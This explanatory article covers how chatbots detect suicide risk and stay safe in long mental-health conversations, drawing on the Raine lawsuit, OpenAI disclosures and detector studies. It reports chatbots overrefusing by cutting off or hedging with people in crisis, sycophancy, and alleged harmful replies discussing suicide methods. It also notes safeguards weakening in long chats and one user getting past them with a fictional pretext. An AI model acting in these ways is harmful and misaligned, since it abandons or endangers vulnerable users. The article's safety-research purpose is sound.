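# Designing chatbots to detect crisis and stay safe in long mental-health conversations

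## Why chatbots must notice a crisis and stay safe in long conversations

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that has learned to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. People use chatbots for homework and computer code, and some also tell them about loneliness, grief and thoughts of suicide, which clinicians call suicidal ideation. They send these messages to general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which were not built as mental-health services, to companion apps, which offer users a character to befriend, and to products built for emotional support.

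Some people mention suicide in their first message, while others raise it only after weeks of talking about school or work, when the conversation is already hundreds of messages long. To protect both groups, a chatbot has to recognise signs of danger, reply without adding to the danger, and help the person reach someone who can act. It has to do this as reliably at message 400 as at message one, which is hard because of the way chatbots produce replies.

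### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because of the randomness, the same conversation can get a good reply on one run and a worse one on the next.

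The text that goes into this calculation includes much more than the user's latest message. At the top stands the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer writes and the user normally never sees. It might state what the chatbot is for, what tone to take and what to do if someone mentions self-harm. Below it come the turns of the conversation in order, a turn being one message from either the user or the chatbot. The model itself keeps no running memory between turns. Each time the user writes something, the software feeds in the system prompt and the whole transcript again, with the new message at the end. (Engineers store some of the intermediate calculations to save time, but the principle is the same.)

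If a user wrote at turn 3 that they had lost their job, that fact can still shape the reply at turn 200, though nothing guarantees that it will. The transcript also includes the chatbot's own replies, so a bad answer at turn 80 becomes part of the text that the model continues from at turn 82. A system prompt of 500 words makes up most of the text at the start of a conversation, but only about 2% after 300 turns of 80 words each. Its influence need not shrink at the same rate, since developers train models to give system prompts special weight, but 24,000 words of other text can now affect the reply too.

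A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a conversation outgrows it, the software has to drop or summarise the oldest part. A new conversation starts from an empty transcript unless the product has a memory feature that copies in notes from earlier ones. As a result, the chatbot may no longer have access to something a user disclosed days earlier.

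Training also affects safety in long conversations. Developers first train a model on general text, then on sample conversations and ratings of its replies. In this later stage, the model learns most of its safe habits, such as suggesting a hotline when someone mentions suicide. Most of these samples are short, often a single message and reply, partly because long conversations are expensive to write and grade. A conversation of several hundred turns is very different from any of them.

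### How often people in crisis write to a chatbot

Many developers add a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories such as "possible risk" and "no risk". Its sensitivity is the share of real risk cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that involve real risk. Drift is a decline in a chatbot's detection or behaviour as a conversation goes on.

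The main public estimate of how often these cases arise comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. (Intent means some intention to act on suicidal thoughts, with or without a plan.) ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week (Dawn, *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT*, 2025).

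The two percentages use different criteria. OpenAI counted users only if they showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but its count of messages also included hints and thoughts of suicide without any intent. The share of messages is still smaller, presumably because someone who discloses a plan may also send many messages about other things.

Neither figure measures how many people are in danger, because a novelist or a worried friend could set off a flag and a person who hides a plan would not. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that the estimates might change significantly as it refined its definitions and methods. The figures are also more than a year old.

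Because messages with real signs of risk are rare, even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 500 of a million messages (0.05%) carry such signs, and a classifier has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 475 of the 500 and misses 25. It also flags 1% of the 999,500 harmless messages, or about 9,995. Only 475 of the 10,470 alarms are therefore real, a precision of roughly 4.5%. With a specificity of 99.9%, precision rises to 32%, but false alarms still outnumber real ones by about two to one.

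OpenAI made the same point in a footnote, comparing the task to testing for a rare disease. It said it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. False positives also inflate prevalence estimates. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless messages and nobody corrected for it, the apparent share of risky messages would double. A detector that missed one in twenty of those 1.2 million people would overlook 60,000 of them every week.

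### The Raine case

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26 of that year. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the suit the first of its kind against the company.

Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, according to his parents' complaint, as retold in AI Incident Database's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025). By late autumn he was asking it about his mental health. His parents allege that over the following months and thousands of chats, ChatGPT became his closest confidant, worked to displace his ties to his family and discussed methods of suicide with him in increasing detail. In the complaint they count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam, 1,275 by ChatGPT, and 377 messages that OpenAI's own systems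 flagged. They allege that the conversation still continued because OpenAI put engagement and session length ahead of their son's safety (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI denies responsibility. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company said in its answer to the complaint that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. It also pointed out that its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm, and objected that the parents had cited only selected excerpts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

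Nobody disputes Adam's age, his death or his heavy use of ChatGPT. The two sides disagree about whether the chatbot contributed to his death, and outsiders cannot judge how typical the excerpts are while the transcripts stay sealed. The numbers on each side are compatible, because a chatbot can point someone to a hotline a hundred times and still write harmful things in between. If the count of 377 flags is right, detection worked at least some of the time, and the failure lay in what the system did after a flag.

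The case is still open. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy grouped it with eleven other suits against OpenAI, despite Matthew Raine's opposition, and paused them all until a judge could take charge of the group (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits and was before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to stricter liability rules, or a service, as the company argues.

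### What OpenAI admitted in August 2025

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) the day the Raines sued. The company conceded that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI also reported that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how severe a message was and let through content they should have blocked. It was researching how to make the model respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another.

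OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations is credible, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. But OpenAI did not say how many messages it takes for the safeguards to weaken or how often this happens, and it was outside researchers who published measurements of drift. Some outside testing also left out long conversations. In an August 2025 study of how chatbots respond to questions about suicide, the researchers did not attempt any conversation of several turns (Fortune, 2025).

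In its October post, OpenAI reported progress, estimating that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new test of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. This selection makes the test harder than a sample of ordinary chats, but it also means the score cannot be converted into a failure rate for everyday use. The post does not give the number or length of the conversations. Its chart covers conversations in which users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Such requests are easier to recognise than the remarks of someone who is slowly losing hope and never asks for anything dangerous.

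### Three problems for the designer

Many people at risk of suicide never mention it outright. They give indirect signals, which either leave out the word or indicate risk only in light of earlier messages. A user who asks how to find a new home for a dog may just be moving house. But if the same user wrote 60 turns earlier that everyone would be better off without them, the question may be a sign of suicide risk. A classifier that checks one message at a time will miss this connection, while one that treats every sad remark as a warning will raise so many false alarms that the real cases are hard to find.

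Once a chatbot has detected a risk, each reply must meet the same standard for the rest of the conversation, whether the user is on the second turn or the five-hundredth, and even if they have spent the past hour arguing with its refusals. Repeating the same reply is not enough. If OpenAI's figure in the Raine case is correct, ChatGPT suggested outside help more than 100 times and the conversations continued regardless.

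A chatbot must also serve the user's interest over months, and it can fail to do so even if every reply looks acceptable. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This encourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. Some users also come to depend on the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, obligations or wellbeing, which is called emotional reliance. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It estimated the same share for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, with some overlap between the two groups.

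Whether companies want to prevent such attachment is disputed. OpenAI wrote that its goal is not to hold people's attention. In a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California order, lawyers for several other families allege that the company designed ChatGPT to foster dependency through features including its memory of personal details, human-like manner and constant availability. This is difficult for designers because some of these features also protect people. A chatbot that remembers what a user confided months earlier has a better chance of recognising a crisis, but is also harder for a lonely user to leave.

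## Defining levels of risk and the right response to each

Developers need a written definition of each level of risk and the right response to it before they build the detector, the training data and the tests. When a user writes, "I can't keep doing this," someone labelling examples for a classifier has to decide whether the message counts as possible risk. Someone writing sample replies for training has to know whether the chatbot should ask about suicide, and a tester has to know whether a reply that offers only sympathy passes. Unless all three use the same definition, developers may train a chatbot to respond in one way and then mark it down for doing so.

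Defining risks and the right responses to them is the first of five steps in OpenAI's safety work on ChatGPT. The company writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the features of sensitive conversations and the replies it does and does not want. It uses these guides to train its models and to evaluate them before and after release. In October 2025, a new version of GPT-5 scored 91% for compliance in OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. These scores measure compliance with OpenAI's own guides, so a company with laxer guides could report the same score for worse replies.

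### The six questions of the Columbia scale

Clinicians often grade suicidal thoughts and behaviour with Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, whose 2026 screening version has six questions. The clinician asks everyone whether, in the past month, they have wished to be dead (passive suicidal ideation) and whether they have thought of killing themselves (active ideation). If they have thought of killing themselves, the clinician also asks whether they have considered how, whether they have some intention of acting, and whether they have worked out a plan they intend to carry out. The clinician asks everyone the last question, about past attempts and preparations, even if they report no current suicidal thoughts.

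For each risk level, the table lists the response Columbia University suggests for primary care and a version adapted here for a chatbot. The example messages are invented.

| Level | A user might write | Response in primary care | Possible chatbot response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | "I wouldn't mind not waking up tomorrow." | Referral to mental-health care | Acknowledge the feeling and ask directly about thoughts of suicide |
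| 2. Thoughts of killing oneself | "I've been thinking about killing myself." | Referral to mental-health care | Ask about intent; suggest a hotline and a trusted person |
| 3. Thoughts about how | "I've thought about how, but I'd never do it." | Referral to mental-health care | As for level 2, and talk about making the user's surroundings safer |
| 4. Some intention to act | "I'm starting to think I'll really do it." | Mental-health consultation and safety precautions | Urge contact with a crisis or emergency service now; ask who is nearby |
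| 5. Plan and intention | "I've decided on the day." | Mental-health consultation and safety precautions | As for level 4, and keep talking while the user makes contact |
| 6. Attempt or preparation | "I've written everyone a goodbye letter." | Consultation and precautions if within three months; otherwise referral | If recent, as for level 5; if long ago, ask about the present |

A chatbot usually has less information than a clinician who has used the scale. When a clinician records level 2, the patient has answered "no" to the questions about method, intent and plan. A chatbot that receives the message "I've been thinking about killing myself" has no answer to any of them. The written definition should therefore include "unknown" as a value for intent, and the chatbot should never treat "unknown" as a "no" but should ask about intent.

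The six questions also leave out people who injure themselves without wanting to die, although the full Columbia scale records such injuries. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe this kind of self-injury as a separate behaviour that often occurs alongside suicidal thoughts. They count past self-injury and past suicide attempts as the most reliable signs of future risk. A chatbot needs a separate entry for self-injury, with its own replies.

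### Why a level is not a prediction

Columbia University also publishes a version of the screener that carries the labels low, moderate and high risk. NHS England tells staff not to use such labels. According to its *Staying safe from suicide* (2025), 17 people a day die by suicide in the UK. Five of them are in contact with mental-health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England says this is because suicidal impulses can shift within minutes. Its advice follows the national guideline on self-harm, which rules out using risk scales or low, medium and high categories to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment.

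The ratings can still be informative even if four in five deaths occur among patients rated low or no risk. Suppose staff give that rating to 95 of every 100 patients, and 80% of deaths occur among them. The other five patients then account for 20% of deaths, so their individual risk is nearly five times that of the 95. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, also object that the guideline drew strong conclusions from a review of very little evidence. But even when a high-risk label is informative, most people who receive it will not die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

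Both sides of this dispute allow for limited use of risk levels in a chatbot. A level can describe what the user has disclosed so far and set the minimum for the next reply. It should never be a reason to offer someone no help. It also has to be open to change at every turn because, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, people can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation.

NHS England wants clinicians to work out with each patient what makes them less safe, such as drinking or feeling like a burden, and what protects them, such as a brother they are close to. A chatbot can note the same things when a user mentions them. These details are more useful for writing a reply than a risk rating from one to six, because the chatbot can use them to suggest someone the user might call that night.

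### What gatekeeper training asks of a layperson

The Columbia scale helps to sort what people disclose, but someone first has to notice that a person is in trouble and start the conversation. Gatekeeper training prepares laypeople to do this. The best-known programme is QPR (Question, Persuade and Refer). In a paper for the QPR Institute, its creator, the psychologist Paul Quinnett, compares it to CPR, in which a bystander keeps someone alive until professionals take over. Gatekeepers learn to recognise warning signs, ask the person directly whether they are thinking of suicide, listen, persuade them to accept help and get them to someone qualified. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention* notes that the course includes an explicit disclaimer that QPR is an emergency response by ordinary citizens, not treatment.

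People often hesitate to ask about suicide because they fear planting the idea. NHS England says that talking openly about it does not do this and often brings relief. It also advises against leading questions such as "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?", which invite a "no".

One of the people Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots might act as the equivalent of gatekeepers instead of as emergency services. This is a sensible standard for a general-purpose assistant. It requires the chatbot to notice signs of crisis, ask about them and refer the user to help, but not to diagnose or treat. A product sold as a mental-health tool needs a stricter standard because its sellers have promised more.

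The evidence for gatekeeper training is more about the trainees than the people they are meant to help. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* covers 28 courses with 427 participants. Their knowledge and confidence rose substantially, and most of the gains lasted six months, but they reported only slightly more gatekeeper behaviour, such as asking depressed people about suicide. The review *Suicide prevention curriculum development for health and social care students* describes a randomised trial of QPR by Jacobson and colleagues (2012). Students who took the course improved more in knowledge, confidence and skills than those still waiting to take it, but referral and gatekeeper behaviour improved in both groups.

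These results apply only partly to chatbots. Human trainees seem to know what to do but seldom do it, whereas a developer can train a chatbot to ask every time. But a chatbot cannot sit with someone or drive them to a hospital. Quinnett's programme is based on the idea that the person most likely to prevent your suicide is someone you already know, so for a chatbot, "refer" should include friends and relatives as well as hotlines.

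### Suicide alone or a wider range of crises

A suicide-only definition is easier to write and test, but it leaves out other emergencies. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) sort messages into six kinds of crisis, plus a seventh label for no crisis. The six are thoughts of suicide, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, problems with drugs or alcohol (including withdrawal), and dangerous risk-taking. Their panel of clinicians, AI researchers and academics who had lived with mental illness added risk-taking partly because of the Columbia scale and partly because the draft had no category for people who described dangerous behaviour.

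The team then selected 2,252 messages from more than 239,000 in 12 public datasets, using 206 to check the method and the other 2,046 to test five language models. An LLM judge, a language model that grades replies against a written rubric, scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Two of the models, gpt-5-nano and deepseek-v3.2-exp, very rarely gave harmful replies, while the other three did so markedly more often, especially about self-harm and suicide. All five handled indirect signals poorly. Newer models have replaced these, so the categories will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

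The method gives each message a single label, which would be risky in a working product. A user who is drinking heavily and thinking about suicide fits at least two categories, and a system that recorded only the drinking might never ask about suicide. A chatbot's definition should allow several labels at once.

Testing by the advocacy group Common Sense Media suggests that chatbots can miss other emergencies when developers concentrate on suicide. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the group's researchers and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 conditions common among teenagers, using teen accounts where the companies offered them. Replies to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm had improved significantly, but the chatbots still missed signs of psychosis, mania, eating disorders and other conditions, even when testers spread several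 symptoms over a conversation. They often offered a medical or lifestyle explanation where a psychiatrist would have seen an emergency. The tests date from November 2025 and did not examine whether teenagers came to harm or followed the chatbots' advice.

OpenAI takes a middle course with three risk areas: suicide and self-harm, emotional reliance, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. It estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, roughly half the share who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

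Each added crisis category needs its own description of a good reply, because what helps in one crisis may not help in another. A hotline number does little for a panic attack, and warm agreement can strengthen a delusion. A small team could reasonably start with suicide and self-harm, provided it states that its definition of crisis covers only those and does not advertise the chatbot as safe for mental health in general.

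### Harmful help and overrefusal

A chatbot can fail a person at risk in two ways. It can give harmful help, such as supplying dangerous information or agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless. It can also overrefuse, which means refusing, hedging or withdrawing when it could safely have helped. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation can also cause harm, because it abandons someone in the middle of a crisis. They add that showing a crisis number and ending the chat is not necessarily adequate support by clinical standards.

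Companies have chosen different responses to risk. In Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of policies from February 2026, Google's Gemini responds to a likely case of suicide or self-harm by directing the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT responds with empathy and grounding exercises, which direct attention to the immediate surroundings, and points the user to professional care.

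The two failures also harm different people. A reply that fails to direct the user to help is most dangerous for someone who is about to act, while a chatbot that shuts down at the first sad remark does the most harm to someone who can't afford a therapist. False alarms increase the number of people cut off. In the earlier example of a classifier with 99% specificity, only about one alarm in 22 was real. If every alarm ended the conversation, about 21 people who weren't at risk would lose it for each person who was.

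The response to a weak or ambiguous signal should do no damage if the alarm is false. A kind, direct question meets that test, since a user who is merely tired can say so and carry on. More forceful steps can wait for clearer evidence of intent. The definition should also label harmful replies and unnecessary refusals separately. If testers only mark replies as good or bad, a developer can remove harmful replies by making the chatbot refuse more, and the score will not show the help users lost.

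### Fiction, research, dark humour and a worried friend

Some messages mention suicide for reasons unrelated to the user's own risk. A novelist may be writing a scene in which a family learns of a suicide, or a student may be writing an essay on prevention. But a chatbot cannot check whether the reason a user gives is true. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by Django Ellenhorn, who got past a chatbot's safeguards while suicidal by claiming an innocent purpose.

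A workable rule is to judge a request more by what the reply would contain than by its stated purpose. The chatbot leaves out details that would help someone carry out a suicide attempt, whoever asks, but it can include nearly everything else. A novelist can still get a scene with the phone call, the silence afterwards and the brother's anger, and a student can still get suicide rates, risk factors and evidence on prevention. The rule withholds little from either of them, and it keeps dangerous details from someone who presents a real crisis as fiction.

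Dark humour calls for a lighter response. "Guess I'll just die, then" after a failed exam is usually a joke, and replying with a list of hotline numbers would discourage the user from joking or confiding again. The chatbot can answer in the same tone and ask how bad things really are. If the user has said earlier that they feel like a burden, the chatbot should respond to the same joke with a serious question.

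A user who is worried about a friend is already what suicide prevention programs call a gatekeeper, so the most useful reply explains how to ask the friend about suicide, how to listen and where to take them for help. A chatbot that treats every mention of suicide as a sign that the user is at risk will send this person a hotline message meant for someone who is suicidal. Because some people say "a friend" when they mean themselves, the chatbot should also ask how the user is doing.

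### How far clinicians disagree

Clinicians do not always agree on what a good reply is, which makes written definitions harder to settle. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental-health situations, and they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Two clinicians approving replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, but 68% of the time if each approved 80%, which is only slightly below 71%. OpenAI's post does not give the share of replies that clinicians approved.

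Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement in more detail in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the five-point scales. For each quality, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between replies. The correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor.

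The lowest figure was for how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this quality. In an interview, this psychiatrist said they gave high grades only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Both had understood the question but disagreed about what a chatbot should do for its users.

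The interviews revealed similar differences elsewhere. One psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another worried more about replies so cold that the user would close the chat and never try again. The third stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong for another.

In Jafari and colleagues' figures, psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about replies that might reinforce hallucinations than about replies on suicide, although the paper emphasises that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. The gap between suicide and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, the topic with the least disagreement, was only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The paper also describes the harm scores inconsistently, first with 5 as the best score and later with higher scores meaning more harm, so it is hard to tell how dangerous the strictest psychiatrist found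 the replies. Neither point affects the broader finding that agreement was low.

Three psychiatrists trained in the United States are a small sample, and they saw only single replies, not whole conversations. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), the team later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. An informal poll is weak evidence, but this one makes it less likely that the three raters were unusual.

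### What a designer can do when clinicians differ

The usual remedy for disagreement between raters is to average their scores. In the Stanford data, averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the overall intraclass correlation from 0.27 to 0.53, which counts as fair, and more raters would normally raise it further. Jafari and colleagues object that a stable average can still be meaningless. One psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 for stating the chatbot's limits, and another gave 163 of those replies a 2. The average for those 163 replies is 3, a score neither psychiatrist gave them.

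Their objection is strongest for questions of principle, and a designer can separate those from questions of fact. The question "Does the reply set good boundaries?" mixes the two, but almost any two readers will agree on whether a reply says that the user is talking to an AI. The company can then set a single written policy on whether and how often a reply should say so, and give its reasons. The same approach works for whether a reply asks about suicide, contains dangerous details or names a person or service to contact. The law sets minimum requirements, so some of these decisions are not up to the company.

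For judgements that can't be reduced to yes or no, such as warmth, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to state their approach before they start and keeping the ratings for each approach separate. A developer could then see that a new model scores higher with raters who put safety first but lower with those who prioritise keeping people in the conversation. The researchers also suggest matching the approach to the product. This is feasible for a crisis service, whose users are mostly in distress, but much harder for a general assistant, whose next user could be anyone.

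They also propose using strong disagreement among experts as a signal for human review or more conservative behaviour. Human review is the safer of the two. "Conservative" usually means more warnings and less conversation, which the psychiatrist worried about cold replies considers a failure. A designer who makes the chatbot more guarded whenever experts disagree has implicitly taken one expert's side.

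Patients, carers and peer supporters also know things that psychiatrists may not, such as which replies made them stop talking, though Jafari and colleagues expect that including these groups would add further disagreement. Whatever the group decides, the company should date each version of the definition and keep the old ones. Rescoring a sample of old conversations under each new definition would show how much of any improvement in scores comes from changes to the chatbot and how much from changes to the definition.

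## Building a detector for signs of suicide risk

Once a developer has defined the levels of risk, a detector has to apply the definition to every message a user sends. The detector can be a list of keywords, a small classifier, the chatbot itself, or a fast classifier that passes the messages it flags to a slower, more thorough model. Each option makes different mistakes, so developers often combine them.

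### Keyword lists

A keyword list flags any message that contains a phrase such as "want to die". It takes very little computing power, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, tested one at Cerebral, an American telehealth company whose patients send chat messages to clinicians, not to a chatbot. The list had 275 words and phrases, including "feel terrible" and "hopelessness". In October 2022 it flagged 9,795 of 102,471 messages, but only 529 of those indicated a crisis, so about 95% of the flags were false alarms. Cerebral's definition of a crisis also included domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone else.

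Cerebral then ran the flagged messages through a simple statistical model that weighed the words and short phrases in each one. This raised precision from about 6% to 66% and filtered out only about 3% of the real crises. Before Cerebral introduced the system, patients waited more than nine hours on average for a response to a message. With it, a crisis specialist typically saw an urgent message within about ten minutes.

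The list lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist", so it missed messages that used them. Swaminathan and colleagues give the number of missed crises as 4 in one place and 28 in another, so the list's sensitivity was either 99% or 95%. Even 28 may be too low, because staff recorded a missed crisis only if they learned of it some other way.

Other word lists have similar gaps. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, note that LIWC, a list widely used in psychology, covers hopelessness and suicidal thoughts poorly. They also warn that any kind of detector can score well on a test and still miss an obvious word that is rare in the test messages. They suggest having experts list the most typical expressions of a problem, then checking that the detector recognises each one.

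### Small classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples and can take earlier messages into account. Many general-purpose safety classifiers look for sensitive topics, which works badly in mental-health conversations because such topics come up all the time. A user who writes "I tried to kill myself ten years ago, and I'm glad I survived" has mentioned suicide but may be in no danger now.

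In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) at the digital health company Sword Health built a classifier to detect risk in mental-health conversations. Real crises are rare, so they created training data by having one language model play patients in about 300 scenarios while another played the therapist. A language model then labelled 5,812 of the patients' messages as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk to others. For the test, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a Sword Health chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled 1,134 of their messages, of which only about 42 showed a risk.

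A classifier scores each message and flags those above a threshold the developer chooses. With thresholds set to catch 90% of the risky messages, the larger of the two MindGuard models wrongly flagged 3.1% of the harmless ones, compared with 6.6% for Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, the best general-purpose classifier in the test. The comparison favours MindGuard because Sword Health trained it on the same definitions of risk that the test used, while the other models received them only as instructions with a few examples. The test also had only 42 risky messages, so a few hard cases can change the result.

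Anyone who adopts a ready-made classifier also adopts its definition of risk. MindGuard's training labels count a passive wish to be dead as safe if the user also has strong protective factors. A developer who wants the chatbot to ask about every such wish would have to retrain the model or add another detector.

### The chatbot's own judgement

The chatbot already processes the whole conversation, so a developer can also train or instruct it to detect signs of suicide risk. It is usually much larger than the classifier and can interpret things that a small model cannot.

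Ash, a mental-health app from Slingshot AI, has a chatbot that can offer crisis contacts in a reply and a separate detector that can display a banner. In the detector, a fast model raises flags and a slower language model checks them. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them for research. An LLM judge flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's detector had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot had given crisis contacts on its own.

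The 800 conversations included 536 real cases, but the detector raised only 456 flags, so it caught at most 85% of the real cases. One user had invented a code in which symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and colours for how close the user was to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in code, the detector missed the risk, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis contacts.

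The audit does not show that a chatbot can do without a separate detector. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI. The company trained Ash's model specifically for mental-health conversations, so a general assistant might do worse. A chatbot's detection can also weaken as a conversation grows longer. If a user's reassurances cause the chatbot to miss the risk, a product without a separate detector has no other safeguard.

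Developers can also check the chatbot's replies. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* presents a small, free classifier from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, that flags replies that encourage suicide or help someone attempt it. It runs on an ordinary computer processor, and developers can adjust the balance between false alarms and harmful replies it misses. It cannot detect that a user is in danger if the chatbot's reply is harmless, so it can only supplement a detector that checks users' messages.

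### Anthropic's classifier and crisis banner

Anthropic runs a separate classifier on Claude.ai, its chatbot's website. The company said around the end of 2025 that this small model scans active conversations and flags possible suicidal ideation and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. A banner then offers the user ways to chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find services in their country. The contacts come from ThroughLine's verified network of helplines and services in more than 170 countries, including the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Samaritans in Britain.

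Anthropic also trains Claude to suggest help and tells it to do so in the system prompt. The banner is a backup in case a reply doesn't suggest help. Because the classifier flags fiction, many novelists will see a banner they don't need, but they can ignore it.

Anthropic published scores for Claude's replies to messages about suicide, but it gave no sensitivity or false-alarm rate for the classifier. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many users in danger never see the banner.

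### Sword Health's three-step system

A banner leaves the chatbot's reply unchanged. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a Sword Health system that changes the reply too. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier built in the same way as MindGuard reads each user message together with all earlier turns and labels it as safe, self-harm or harm to others. Sword Health tuned it to miss as few real cases as possible, at the cost of more false alarms.
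2. GPT-5-chat, a much larger model from OpenAI, checks each flagged message against a written policy. It dismisses figures of speech, academic discussion and accounts of past events if nothing points to a current risk.
3. If GPT-5-chat confirms the risk, the software adds instructions to the text from which the chatbot writes its reply. For self-harm, the chatbot should respond with empathy, say openly that it is concerned about the user's safety, suggest a crisis service if the danger is immediate, and keep talking afterwards. If the signal is ambiguous, it should ask a question first.

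The slower model checks only flagged messages, so most users never wait for it. The system also works without retraining the chatbot, so a developer can add it to another company's model.

To test the system, the researchers created 200 patient profiles based on mental-health posts from Reddit. A simulated user played each patient in conversations with two chatbots, GPT-5-chat and the open model Qwen3.5-27B. When the system first confirmed a risk, the conversation split into two versions, one with the added instructions and one without. This produced 662 different transcripts, with a median length of 13 turns. Five licensed psychologists labelled every turn, with at least three assigned to each transcript. They did not know that the study compared two versions. A conversation counted as risky if any of them saw a current risk.

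The researchers measured detection on the 400 transcripts in which the system was switched on. For whole conversations, sensitivity was 0.92 (243 of 264 risky conversations flagged) and specificity was 0.85 (about 20 of 136 safe ones wrongly flagged). These figures cover both self-harm and harm to others. For self-harm alone, sensitivity was 0.91 and the system never wrongly flagged a conversation, so all the false alarms were about harm to others.

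Sensitivity for individual turns was only 0.57. One reason is that the psychologists often disagreed about when a risk began. Where at least two of them saw a risk, they chose the same starting turn in only 61% of conversations. But the system was also slow, raising its first flag at least one turn later than the first psychologist did in 92 of the 264 risky conversations (35%). A user in danger might therefore receive one or more ordinary replies before the instructions take effect.

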